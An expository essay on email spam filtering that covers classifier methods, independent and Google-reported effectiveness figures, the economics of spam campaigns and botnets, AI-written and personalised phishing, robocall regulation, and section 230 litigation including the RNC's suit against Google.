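Spammers can also exploit the good reputation of established email services. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen reported in *The War Against Spam* that spammers were opening thousands of accounts with these services, whose mail was authenticated and came from reputable domains. The services required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, but spammers paid people to solve the puzzles or tricked them into doing so. Google found it harder to stop this outgoing spam than incoming spam, partly because it did not always learn whether the recipient's provider had classified a message as spam.

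### Reading the message

When a sender's reputation is not enough to decide whether a message is spam, a content classifier estimates how likely that is from the message itself. Early classifiers looked for forbidden words. Later ones learned from examples, and Ferrara says that a method called naive Bayes gave some of the best results for many years.

A naive Bayes filter starts with the odds that a message is spam. For each word in the message, it divides the share of spam containing that word by the share of other mail containing it, and multiplies the odds by the result.

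Suppose spam and other mail are equally common, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The word "free" appears in 20 percent of spam and 2 percent of other mail, which multiplies the odds by 10. "Unsubscribe" appears in 40 percent of spam and 10 percent of other mail, which multiplies them by 4. A message containing both words therefore has 40 to 1 odds of being spam, a probability of 97.6 percent (40/41). A real filter does the same with many more words, and some of them, such as a colleague's name, lower the odds.

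The result also depends on the starting odds. If blocklists and reputation checks have already removed enough spam that only one in five remaining messages is spam, those odds are 1 to 4. The same two words then raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent.

The method is "naive" because it assumes that words appear independently of each other within spam and within wanted mail. Under this assumption, a spam message that contains "free" is no more or less likely than other spam to contain "unsubscribe", and the same is true of wanted mail. In practice, many words tend to appear together. Suppose that the only wanted messages containing "free" are shops' newsletters, which all contain "unsubscribe" as well. Both words then appear in 2 percent of wanted mail, instead of the 0.2 percent that independence would imply. If the words are independent in spam, 8 percent of spam contains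 both. With equal amounts of spam and wanted mail, a message containing both words then has an 80 percent chance of being spam, but the naive calculation gives about 98 percent. The filter may still classify most messages correctly, because it only needs to put each one on the right side of a cut-off.

Google's engineers used a more complex method that combined elements of decision trees and logistic regression. It learned how much weight to give each feature and how to combine them. The engineers also wanted to explain why the system had marked a particular message as spam, which they said one type of neural network, for example, could not do. But by 2015 Gmail was using neural networks, according to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts* (2015).

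The cut-off also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so Taylor and colleagues considered treating phishing more aggressively than advertising. Bulk mail was hard to classify because people disagree about which of it is spam. Google defined spam as anything the user did not want, so the correct classification could differ between users.

### Learning from users

Users can correct the filter by clicking "Report Spam" on a message in their inbox or "Not Spam" on one in their spam folder. Google used these clicks to update senders' reputations and retrain the classifier. This gave large providers an advantage, because one person's report could help protect millions of others from the same campaign.

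But many people rarely click either button. Taylor and colleagues described how a new type of spam could get past the filter and be reported by fewer than half of its recipients. If Google assumed every unreported message in an inbox was wanted, most copies would enter the training data as good mail. Wrongly blocked messages were even harder to learn from, because many people hardly ever looked in their spam folder. Google used rules of thumb to choose its examples, along with methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

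Reports can also be wrong or malicious. Cloudmark, a company that sells filters to other providers, tracks how often each user's reports agree with everyone else's. This helps it act on the first few reports of a new campaign without trusting every user equally.

Spammers study the filters, often by sending messages to their own accounts to see what gets through. Taylor and colleagues explained that sorting the spam folder by how suspicious messages looked would encourage users to find mistakes, but would also show spammers how close they were to getting through. Keeping such information from spammers also makes it hard for outsiders to examine how a provider's filter works, though they can still test its results.

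### Filtering before Gmail

Large-scale spam filtering predates Gmail, which is sometimes credited with solving spam. *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford, 2005) reports that AOL blocked 500 billion messages in 2003, the year before Gmail launched. That was about 15,000 per user, or more than forty a day.

Google did not invent sender reputation either. Return Path, an email services company, announced a test version of a reputation service in June 2005, a year before Taylor's paper. Only Once's *Sender Score* (2005) compared the service to a credit score for email senders. Dark Reading's *MAAWG explains messaging reputation assessment* (2009) reported that most large providers were using some form of reputation by then. Cloudmark says its service filters mail for some 180 million people.

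Gmail's system stood out by attaching reputations to authenticated domains when other services mostly used IP addresses, which companies share and spammers can change. It also had many users to learn from. But competitors were using most of the same techniques, and the industry as a whole improved people's inboxes.

### What outside tests found

The best-known independent test of filters from this period is the FTC's. In 2005 its staff created 150 email accounts, 50 with a provider that did not filter mail and 50 with each of two that did. They posted one address from each provider on each of 50 websites, message boards, chat rooms and similar places. According to ASIS's *Web sites provide rich harvest for spammers* (2006), the addresses were the same colour as the page, so visitors could not see them but address-collecting software could find them. Nobody used the accounts for anything else,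 so staff could treat any mail that arrived as spam.

The FTC reported that after five weeks, the unfiltered accounts had received 8,885 spam messages, compared with 1,208 and 422 at the two providers with filters. FTC staff repeated the test in 2007 and got similar results. The table shows the number of messages in the inboxes and, in brackets, the share that each filter apparently stopped.

| Test | No filter | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
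|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, after two weeks | 2,129 | 469 (78%) | 95 (96%) |
| 2005, after five weeks | 8,885 | 1,208 (86%) | 422 (95%) |
| 2007, after two weeks | 718 | 231 (68%) | 55 (92%) |
| 2007, after five weeks | 3,045 | 664 (78%) | 202 (93%) |

The weaker filter improved during both tests. In 2005 it stopped 78 percent of spam in the first two weeks and 89 percent in the next three. In 2007 the figures were 68 and 81 percent. The improvement is consistent with the filters learning to recognise new campaigns, though the type of spam may also have changed.

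In the FTC's 2007 test, customers of the provider with the weaker filter received more than three times as much spam as customers of the provider with the stronger one. The FTC warned that the results might not apply to other providers.

O'Reilly's *FTC fudges spam filter study* (2005) criticized the FTC for assuming that spammers had sent the same amount to all three providers, when many spammers were known to be targeting small providers without filters. If they did so here, the test overstated how well the filters worked. The article also complained that the FTC had not said whether the filtered accounts had spam folders. Without that information, it is unclear how much mail the providers refused outright and how much they set aside for users to check, though this matters less for measuring what reached the inbox.

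The percentages for the first two weeks of the 2007 test also depend mostly on about ten addresses per provider. In that period, 86 percent of the spam at the unfiltered provider went to addresses posted on the FTC's web pages, which made up only ten of the 50 locations. Still, the main finding would be wrong only if the filters were much worse than the test suggested.

The trade columnist Ken Magill went further in *Still Waiting for That E-mail Avalanche* (2005), presenting the FTC's results as a sign that profit-seeking companies were developing better answers to spam than legislators could. The test cannot support this comparison because the CAN-SPAM Act applied equally to all three groups of accounts, so it measured the effect of a filter but not of the law.

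The test also could not detect false positives, because the accounts received no wanted mail. A filter that blocked every message would have scored 100 percent. Lyris, which sold email marketing software, measured false positives by subscribing to legitimate newsletters and counting how many failed to reach the inbox. The FTC cited Lyris's finding that American providers wrongly filtered an average of 3.3 percent in the first quarter of 2005 and 1.4 percent in the second.

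These averages hid large differences. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reported that Gmail misfiled 2.97 percent of the newsletters in Lyris's 2006 test, down from 44 percent the quarter before, which it called a freak peak. Hotmail misfiled 18.2 percent. Lyris had a reason to draw attention to false positives, because its customers wanted their newsletters delivered. Newsletters are also harder to classify than personal mail. But the results show that a filter could keep spam out of an inbox while losing a good deal of mail that people had asked for.

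### Gmail's own figures

More recent figures for Gmail come mostly from Google and do not all measure the same thing. In *How our spam filter works*, Jackson (2007) wrote that Gmail was keeping out more unwanted mail than ever, even though spammers were targeting it more. This describes a trend but does not give the share of spam Gmail caught.

In 2015 Google said that about 0.1 percent of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and that the filter wrongly marked 0.05 percent of wanted mail as spam, eWeek reported. The 0.1 percent is a share of the inbox, so it depends on how much wanted mail a person gets. Someone who receives 1,000 wanted messages and one piece of spam has an inbox that is about 0.1 percent spam. The filter caught 99.9 percent of the spam if spammers sent that person 1,000 messages, and nearly 99.99 percent if they sent 9,000.

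The figure for wanted mail means that a person who receives 20 wanted messages a day would lose one to the spam folder about every 100 days. But this is an average over all types of mail, so newsletters or messages from unfamiliar senders may go missing much more often.

In 2017 Somanchi, the Gmail manager who had announced the 2015 figures, wrote that machine learning had helped Gmail detect spam with more than 99 percent accuracy. "Accuracy" could mean the share of spam that the filter caught or the share of all messages that it classified correctly. A filter that caught no spam at all would still score 99 percent on the second measure if only one message in a hundred were spam.

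The figure people now quote most often comes from *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). Kumaran reports that Gmail stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware (harmful software) and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If those 15 billion are 99.9 percent of the total, roughly 15 million get through every day. The true number may be lower, since Google said "more than" 99.9 percent. Gmail has well over a billion users, so 15 million a day is less than one message per person per month. That is an excellent result for ordinary spam, but the percentage gives a missed advertisement the same weight as a successful phishing message.

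The percentage also depends on which messages Google includes. If Gmail rejected 80 percent of spam when a known spammer's machine connected, missing 0.1 percent of all spam would mean missing 0.5 percent of the remaining spam, which is harder to detect. Google can also count only the misses it learns about, for example through user reports, so a convincing phishing message that nobody reports may be counted as wanted mail.

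The figures could still be right. Google's 2015 and 2023 claims are consistent if about half of incoming mail is spam, and they fit most Gmail users' experience. But Google was describing its own product, and the FTC's tests covered unnamed providers almost two decades ago.

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for email sent to Gmail users. Kumaran reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching them fell by 75 percent after that. Google set stricter rules for bulk senders in 2024.

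### Spam written by AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write fluent text in almost any style. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how much spam these models were writing. They analysed unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains the method. The researchers assumed that people wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to train programs to recognise AI-written text.

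The researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51 percent of spam, but only about 14 percent of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. Nobody can be certain whether a person or AI wrote a given message, and the method might count a change in how spammers write as AI use, though the researchers described their estimate as conservative. Because the estimates come from messages already identified as spam, they also do not measure how many AI-written messages went undetected.

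The researchers found that spammers mostly used AI to improve their wording and write several versions of the same message. Lead author Hao told Columbia Engineering that this made spam harder to detect and potentially more convincing, but that attackers had not really changed their strategies. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, another of the researchers, did not think AI-written spam was a serious worry as long as it remained text.

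The order of the checks in a filter helps explain why Cidon could be relaxed about it. Better writing does not remove a machine from a blocklist, make a forged address pass SPF or give a new domain a good reputation. AI mainly affects the content classifier, which can rely less on clumsy English as a sign of spam. AI can also produce many versions of one message, which makes it harder to use a report about one copy to block the rest, unless they share something else, such as a link or a sending domain.

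Newer evidence is less reassuring. *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described attacks that avoided many familiar warning signs. Proofpoint, the security company behind the findings, sells a product that tries to detect a message's intent instead, so it has an interest in showing that older methods are failing. A month later, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that criminals were selling software that automates the old practice of testing messages against filters and revising them.

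The companies that run spam filters may also supply the AI that spammers use. Although Google makes both Gemini and Gmail's filter, it still went to court in June 2026, suing a suspected Chinese cybercrime group and alleging that the group had used Gemini to help create spam messages (Claims Journal, *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says*, 2026).

Messages that AI tailors to one person may be the greater danger. Personal details have long made phishing more effective. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University, which Ferrara describes, 16 percent of people gave up their login details when a message came from a stranger, and 72 percent did when it appeared to come from a friend. At that time, attackers usually had to research each victim by hand to personalise messages.

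*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested phishing messages on 7,700 participants. To personalise messages, an AI system automatically searched the web for each person's email address and used the information it found. People were almost three times as likely to click on a personalised message as on a generic one. Whether a person or an AI had written a generic message made little difference. Personalisation therefore mattered much more than polished writing, and the study found that it cost very little.

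The experiment measured whether people clicked, not how many such messages a provider's filter would stop. But these messages are harder to filter than ordinary spam. Blocklists, reputation scores and user reports work best when a spammer sends a lot of mail from one place, because the first recipients' complaints help protect everyone else. If each victim gets a different message from an account with a clean record, the filter may have no earlier complaints to learn from.

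## The economics of spam and of filtering

Mailbox providers paid for spam filtering themselves because spam was bad for their business, and no law required them to filter as thoroughly as they did. Users tend to blame their provider when junk fills their inbox, and they can see every day whether the filter is working. Free accounts made it fairly easy to try a competitor, although switching meant giving everyone a new address. Spam also cost providers money even when customers didn't complain, because their servers had to receive and store it.

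The provider also kept most of the benefit of a better filter. When Gmail's filter improves, only Gmail's users get less spam, which helps Google win customers. Ferrara writes that the large email companies invested heavily in detection and kept their methods secret, partly to preserve this advantage. Ferrara also suggests that once detection was nearly perfect, improving it further might not have been worth the cost.

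Mailbox providers were under less pressure to avoid false positives than to block spam, because people notice spam in their inbox at once but may never find out about a wanted message in the spam folder. Providers also had little reason to reduce the amount of spam being sent. Shutting down a spammer helps every provider, including those that did nothing, so each would rather leave the work to someone else. Hosting firms and banks that served spammers had even less reason to act, because the spammers were paying them. Similarly, whether an AI company has a reason to prevent a harm depends on who suffers from it.

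### When spam pays

A spam campaign makes money as long as:

share of messages delivered × sales per delivered message × profit per sale > cost per message sent

Suppose a million messages cost $10 to send, one in every 500,000 that reach an inbox leads to a sale, and each sale brings a profit of $50 before the cost of sending. Without filters, a million messages produce two sales worth $100, and the spammer clears $90. A filter that stops 80 percent of the messages cuts the income to $20, which still covers the cost. At 90 percent the spammer breaks even, and at 95 percent the income falls to $5 and the spammer loses money.

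The spammer can respond by finding a cheaper way to send. Suppose a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control, cuts the cost to $1 per million messages. The campaign is then profitable even against the 95 percent filter, because the 20 million messages needed to make the same two sales cost only $20. So if sending is cheap enough, a filter can increase the total amount of spam sent.

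Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues wrote in *Spamalytics* (2008) that blocklists had driven spammers to build large botnets, and that content filters had forced them to vary every message and send even more spam. The paper cited an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day.

Spammers also care about the average filter, not the best one. Suppose 80 percent of addresses belong to providers that stop 99 percent of spam, and the other 20 percent have no filter. Overall, 20.8 percent of spam gets through. If those providers improve to 99.9 percent, their users see a tenth as much spam as before, but the overall share falls only to 20.1 percent, so the spammer's income hardly changes. This helps explain how inboxes could improve so much while spammers kept sending.

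### What one campaign earned

Before 2008, public estimates of what spam earned were mostly guesswork. An IBM employee had said that spam from one botnet, Storm, brought in "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues checked this claim by infiltrating Storm in the spring of 2008.

Storm's operators ran a few master servers, which sent orders to the hijacked computers through intermediary machines. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became intermediaries. As orders passed through, the researchers' software replaced the links in the spam with links to websites the researchers had built. One site copied an online pharmacy that mainly sold "male enhancement" drugs. Another imitated a site that tricked visitors into installing Storm's malware by offering them an electronic postcard.

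Storm would have sent the spam anyway. The copies were safer than the originals because the pharmacy showed an error message at checkout and the postcard program only reported that someone had run it. The table shows what happened to the messages in two of the campaigns.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
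| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases or programs run | 28 | 316 |
| Messages sent per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 |

The 28 shopping carts totaled $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. The researchers could not tell whether these people would have completed their purchases. Because the count is so small, the same campaign could easily have produced 20 or 40 carts by chance.

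At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, the pharmacy spam would have cost more than $25,000 to send. A spammer working on commission would have kept only about half of the sales revenue. On these figures, the campaign would have broken even only if sending had cost about one-twentieth as much.

Yet Storm's operators kept sending pharmacy spam, so it was presumably profitable. Kanich and colleagues thought the operators were advertising their own pharmacy through computers they had hijacked, instead of selling the service to someone else. Their main expense would then have been the equivalent of two or three good programmers. The researchers estimated that they had seen only about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity. Scaled up, the campaign would have taken in about $9,500 per active day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. They called this a single data point and warned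 other researchers not to assume the same sales rate for other campaigns.

The researchers also tested the spam filters of the time independently, by adding their own accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox. Yahoo let through fewer, and Hotmail none. The researchers cautioned against ranking the providers on one campaign. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective defence, and together they received a substantial amount of Storm's spam. As in the example above, poorly protected addresses may have kept the campaign going.

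With margins this thin, a small charge for sending email might have made the campaign unprofitable. A thousandth of a cent per message would have come to $10 per million messages, more than the pharmacy's sales from that many. Bill Gates's 2004 proposal for email postage relied on the same logic. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the proposal's failure to the belief that the internet's democratic promise depended on free access. Botnet operators could also have avoided postage by leaving the owners of the hijacked computers to pay it.

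### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Drawing on studies by researchers who had infiltrated spammers' operations, they put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million. By these estimates, spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar of revenue it generated.

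Rao and Reiley's cost estimate combines users' time with spending on technology, according to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a commentary by an economist who had discussed their paper at a conference. The cost to users is the number of messages that get past filters multiplied by the cost of each to its recipient. Filters therefore reduce the cost to users but add to spending on technology. Rao and Reiley thought the total would have been much higher without filters, but the market's solution was still expensive.

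The ratio of 100 to 1 is rough. It compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so a fully worldwide ratio would be higher. The ratio depends heavily on the value assigned to the few seconds it takes to delete a message. Digitopoly also puts the spammers' benefit at around $300 million, which would reduce the ratio to about 67 to 1. But the costs would far exceed the revenue even if these estimates were off by a factor of ten.

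Spam does so much more harm than it earns that society can gain by spending a lot to stop it. But a mailbox provider that spent the money would get only its own users' share of the benefit, and its competitors would get the rest for free. In practice, journalists, volunteers and academics started the best-known attempts to stop spam at its source.

### Disconnecting McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists, had warned about it for several years, but it stayed online. McColo paid the companies that connected it to the internet, and most of the spam went to inboxes that others ran. The Washington Post blogger Brian Krebs and other researchers persuaded McColo's internet providers to cut it off, which they did on 11 November 2008.

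Spam fell by 50 to 75 percent worldwide after the McColo shutdown, according to Hines's *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (2009). Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed a sharp drop at a medium-sized British internet provider, but also found that some cruder detection methods worked less well afterwards. Much of the spam that disappeared had probably been easy to block. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) concluded that the relief people felt may have depended on their filter. People whose filters already caught most of the botnets' spam had little to gain.

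Spamhaus had predicted that the gangs would infect many more computers to replace those that depended on McColo's servers. By some point in 2009, spam was back at its earlier level, according to *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009). The shutdown forced botnet operators to rebuild but did not permanently raise the cost of sending spam. Spamhaus also feared that the shutdown had disrupted any police investigations into McColo's customers.

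### Following the money to the banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something spammers would find harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, focused on those advertising medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases.

A single sale could involve many businesses. One of the messages they traced was an advertisement for Viagra, which a botnet sent on 27 October. The shop's domain name came from a Russian registrar, the server that translated the name into an internet address was in China, and the website was in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the bank was in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the order arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India. The spammer usually worked on commission for an "affiliate program", which designed the shop and arranged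 payment and delivery.

Spammers could replace most of these services quickly. Domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and thousands of companies rented out servers. But the 76 purchases for which the researchers obtained payment records went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods in the study, weighted by the amount of spam.

Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and payment companies that offered a faster route withheld some of the money in case of problems. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found that many affiliate programs had changed banks. Almost all of those had moved to another bank in the original group, and only one new bank appeared.

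Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that the American banks that issue credit cards refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that spammers used. Investigators could identify those banks with a few undercover purchases and update the list of them faster than an affiliate program could find a new bank. American card issuers had already refused some payments for online gambling.

Preventing customers from paying would do more than a filter to stop spammers from breaking even. A spammer can make up for a lower delivery rate by sending more messages, but if customers cannot pay, the profit per sale is zero and sending more spam will not help.

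The plan would also depend on merchants correctly stating what they sold, and most did. All the software sellers in the study used the right category code, as did the sellers in 85 percent of the pharmacy purchases. The researchers suggested that this was because Visa fined banks heavily for false codes. If so, a private rule enforced with fines changed the behaviour of businesses that largely ignored the CAN-SPAM Act.

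Levchenko and colleagues showed where the spam business was vulnerable, but they did not test whether blocking payments reduces spam. They assumed that each affiliate program used the same bank for all its shops. They also observed that any pressure the card networks were already applying had not been enough. The banks earned fees from these sales, which may have been legal in the banks' own countries. Blocking payments also does not stop criminals who steal passwords, because they do not need a merchant account.

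### Where the abuse went

Filters made bulk advertising less profitable but didn't end it, since nearly half of all email is still spam. They also gave criminals a reason to look for kinds of abuse that could make money without reaching millions of inboxes.

The Storm experiment already gave a hint of one of these, because deceiving people worked much better than selling to them. Per message sent, people ran the postcard program about 47 times as often as they tried to buy from the pharmacy.

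Targeted fraud can also earn far more per success. Suppose a fake invoice brings in $50,000 and one attempt in 5,000 works. Each message then earns $10 on average, over a million times as much as one of Storm's pharmacy advertisements. A criminal can spend several dollars studying each victim and still profit from a few thousand messages, sent slowly enough to avoid attention. AI can personalise messages cheaply, which lowers the main cost of this kind of fraud.

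*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), which compares spam filters with other software that acts for its users, reports that inboxes improved substantially while the best-resourced criminals moved from bulk spam to targeted phishing and business email compromise. The paper does not measure the size of this shift or show that filters caused it. But the break-even condition would predict such a shift, and the rapid growth in phishing that an industry group counted in 2004 and 2005 is also consistent with it.

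The evidence that filters pushed spam into other channels is weaker. Issues in Science and Technology attributes spam's survival partly to its spread into texting, search engines and social media. But in Ferrara's timeline, spam reached instant messaging in 1997 and search engines in 1998, long before email filters were very good. Text message spam followed in 2007 and automated social media accounts in 2010, as more people began using those services. This suggests that some of the spread came from spammers following their audience, which they probably would have done even without email filters. Either way, an email filter does not protect anyone from a fraudulent text message, and a company that runs a different service may have less reason to pay for its own filter.

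### Robocalls

Robocalls, automated phone calls with a recorded message, show what can happen when that reason is weaker. They have much in common with spam. Internet calling made them very cheap, callers could display a false number, and many of the worst offenders were abroad. But phone companies in the United States did not solve the problem on their own.

Unwanted calls annoy the customers of the phone company that delivers them. But a call may first pass through several other companies, which can earn money from each call they carry without ever dealing with the person it annoys. The delivering company also has less information than a mailbox provider, because it has to decide whether to connect a call before anyone has spoken. Phone companies also have a general legal duty to connect calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, made clear only in 2019 that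 they could block suspected robocalls by default.

Phone companies also had little to gain from being the first to adopt caller authentication. Under the American system, known as STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the number. The company that delivers the call then checks the signature. The company that signs the call bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other companies' customers.

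Email authentication faced a similar problem, but large mailbox providers could get around it by refusing or filtering unauthenticated mail. Anyone who wanted to reach Gmail's users had to meet Google's conditions. Phone companies had less freedom to refuse calls, so Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019. The FCC then ordered large phone companies to use the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. Mailbox providers had adopted email authentication without the compulsory standard that the FTC once considered.

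A fraudster who rents genuine phone numbers can pass authentication, as a spammer with a new domain can, and a phone company that profits from the calls has little reason to investigate. The FCC therefore also required phone companies to file their plans for preventing robocalls in a public database, and barred other companies from accepting calls directly from any company not listed there. A company that ignored the rule could lose access to the American phone network, which gave it a financial reason to protect people who were not its customers.

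## The legal protection and the power of mailbox providers

Mailbox providers wrote and paid for their spam filters themselves, so "market-led" fairly describes who did the work. But they could filter so freely because the law allowed it. They were already refusing billions of spam messages in 2003, and courts have since declined to make them deliver every message. American phone companies, by contrast, did not get clear permission to block suspected robocalls by default until 2019. The largest mailbox providers have used their freedom to filter to set rules for all bulk senders.

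### What private filtering owed to law

While the 2003 bills were pending, the Cato Institute's witness worried that marketers who complied with a federal law would claim a right to have their mail delivered. Congress ruled this out in the CAN-SPAM Act. Under FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 7707*, the Act does not affect whether other laws allow a provider to adopt a policy of "declining to transmit, route, relay, handle, or store" certain types of email.

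This sentence leaves it to other laws to determine whether a provider may block mail. Following every rule in the Act does not entitle a marketer to delivery, but the Act also gives the provider no new defence if the marketer sues. General state laws on trespass, contract and civil wrongs remained in force, so a blocked sender could still try to use those.

The defence came from section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. Section 230 is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but a second part protects companies that block content. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that reprints the text, Congress wanted both to promote the internet and to protect users from offensive material.

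Section 230(c)(2) protects providers in two ways. First, a provider is not liable for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to material that it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material as speech. This covers Gmail's own decision to put a message in the spam folder. A court does not have to agree that the message was spam, because the protection depends on what the provider considers objectionable. Second, a provider is not liable for giving others the technical means to block material, and this part of the law does not mention good faith.

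Mailbox providers' right to sue spammers under the CAN-SPAM Act probably helped them less than their freedom to block mail did, because a provider had to find a spammer before it could collect damages.

The government also pushed the industry towards sender authentication. In autumn 2004 the FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a two-day summit on it. In December 2005 the FTC told Congress that authentication, combined with reputation systems, held "the greatest promise" of ending spammers' anonymity, and promised to keep pressing the industry to adopt it. Google and its competitors had commercial reasons to adopt authentication anyway, so the FTC may only have hastened the change.

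### A blocked sender in court

The fullest test of these protections began in October 2022, when the Republican National Committee (RNC), which runs the national Republican Party, sued Google. The RNC alleged that, from February to September of that year, Gmail had sent its emails to users' spam folders for a short period at the end of each month, when the RNC's fundraising appeals usually brought in the most money. Unlike most spammers, the RNC was writing to people who had signed up for its emails.

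Blocked senders had a poor record in court. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in 2011 that if a provider blocks your email, "the courts aren't going to help you out". In August 2023 Judge Daniel Calabretta, of the federal court for eastern California, dismissed the RNC's case too. *Section 230 Protects Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2023) recounts that the judge cited *Holomaxx v. Microsoft*, an earlier case brought by a bulk mailer, to show that section 230 covers email providers. He held that Google could reasonably consider mass marketing emails objectionable even when they complied with the CAN-SPAM Act and went to people who had once asked for them. He observed that most people have dealt with a company once and then received many emails they no longer wanted.

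The remaining question was whether Google had acted in good faith. The RNC argued that the timing could only mean political hostility, which the judge called "pure speculation". Google had worked with the RNC for nearly a year and made suggestions that improved delivery. The RNC had also tested two versions of an appeal with different links, and only one got through. Goldman took this as a sign that the filter was reacting to how the RNC had built the email rather than to who had sent it.

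The RNC also argued that Gmail was a common carrier, a business such as a railway that has to serve everyone who pays. Calabretta replied that Gmail receives and stores messages that other computers have carried. He added that if the RNC were right, providers such as Gmail would have to deliver every message, including spam, to people's inboxes.

In its amended complaint, the RNC now stressed that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email than before. Google (2024) again claimed immunity, but this time the judge found the allegation of bad faith plausible enough to reject that defence at this early stage of the case. *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection* (Goldman) describes the ruling as a serious setback for filtering, because almost any blocked sender can allege bad faith and force a provider into expensive litigation. Yet Google won again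 in July 2024, because the RNC could not identify any law that Google had broken.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result in January 2026. *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) rests entirely on California law and does not discuss section 230. The judges reasoned that Google provides filtering to Gmail users, and the RNC was not one. Google therefore owed it no duty of care, and the RNC could not sue under California's civil rights law as a customer could. The judges added that imposing such a duty "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering activity". They also refused to order Google to change its behaviour, because the RNC itself said the problem had ended in 2022. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

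Google's strongest protection was therefore that it had no duty to deliver the RNC's mail. Immunity matters more when the blocked party has a better claim. Goldman gives the example of *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that section 230(c)(2) did not protect a security company accused of blocking a competitor's software to harm that competitor. Immunity can also end a case sooner. Google needed more than three years to defeat the RNC, even though the case never reached trial, and a small provider might not be able to afford such a long case.

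Brannon and Holmes (2024), of the Congressional Research Service, thought that if Congress repealed section 230, the First Amendment might still protect some decisions to restrict other people's speech, though probably fewer than the statute does now.

Under these rulings, almost nobody can sue over a filter's mistakes. The sender may lose a lot of money but has no relationship with the provider. The user does, but loses very little, and Calabretta wrote in 2024 that having a few wanted emails land in the spam folder was not "substantially injurious". AI safety filters differ because the person whose request they block is usually the AI company's own customer and may have rights under a contract.

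Calabretta thought a legislature should decide whether this was fair to senders. Texas already had a law requiring email providers to let senders appeal when a filter blocks their messages. Goldman expected that hearing appeals from every spammer would be so expensive that providers would have to turn off their filters, and he read the 2023 ruling as a sign that section 230 overrides the Texas law. When he wrote, nobody had challenged that part of the law in court.

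### Filters that became rules

Because mailbox providers can refuse any message, they can also set conditions for accepting one. Google did this in October 2023, when Kumaran announced new requirements for bulk senders, effective February 2024. In the same announcement, a Yahoo executive endorsed the requirements and hoped they would become "the new industry standard". The table compares Gmail's requirements with the duties in the CAN-SPAM Act.

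| | CAN-SPAM Act | Gmail's rules for bulk senders |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sends commercial email | Domains that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts |
| Identity | Accurate header and a postal address | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Opting out | A working link or reply address | One click, for marketing messages |
| Time to stop sending | Ten business days | Two days |
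| Complaints | No limit | Below 0.3 percent, and preferably below 0.1 |
| Who judges a breach | A court | Google |
| Consequence | Damages, or prison for some offences | Delays, the spam folder or rejection |

Some of Gmail's rules are less strict than they appear. Kumaran announced the two-day limit as a requirement, but Google only recommends it in its guidance for senders. Google does not automatically reject marketing messages that lack one-click unsubscribe. Senders can also meet its DMARC rule with a policy asking other companies to do nothing about messages that fail the check.

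The threshold, on the other hand, is easy to cross, because Google adds up all the mail from one main domain. A company that sends 2,500 messages from its ordinary address and 2,500 from a "promotions" address on the same day is a bulk sender. Its domain then keeps that status permanently, even if it never sends that much again.

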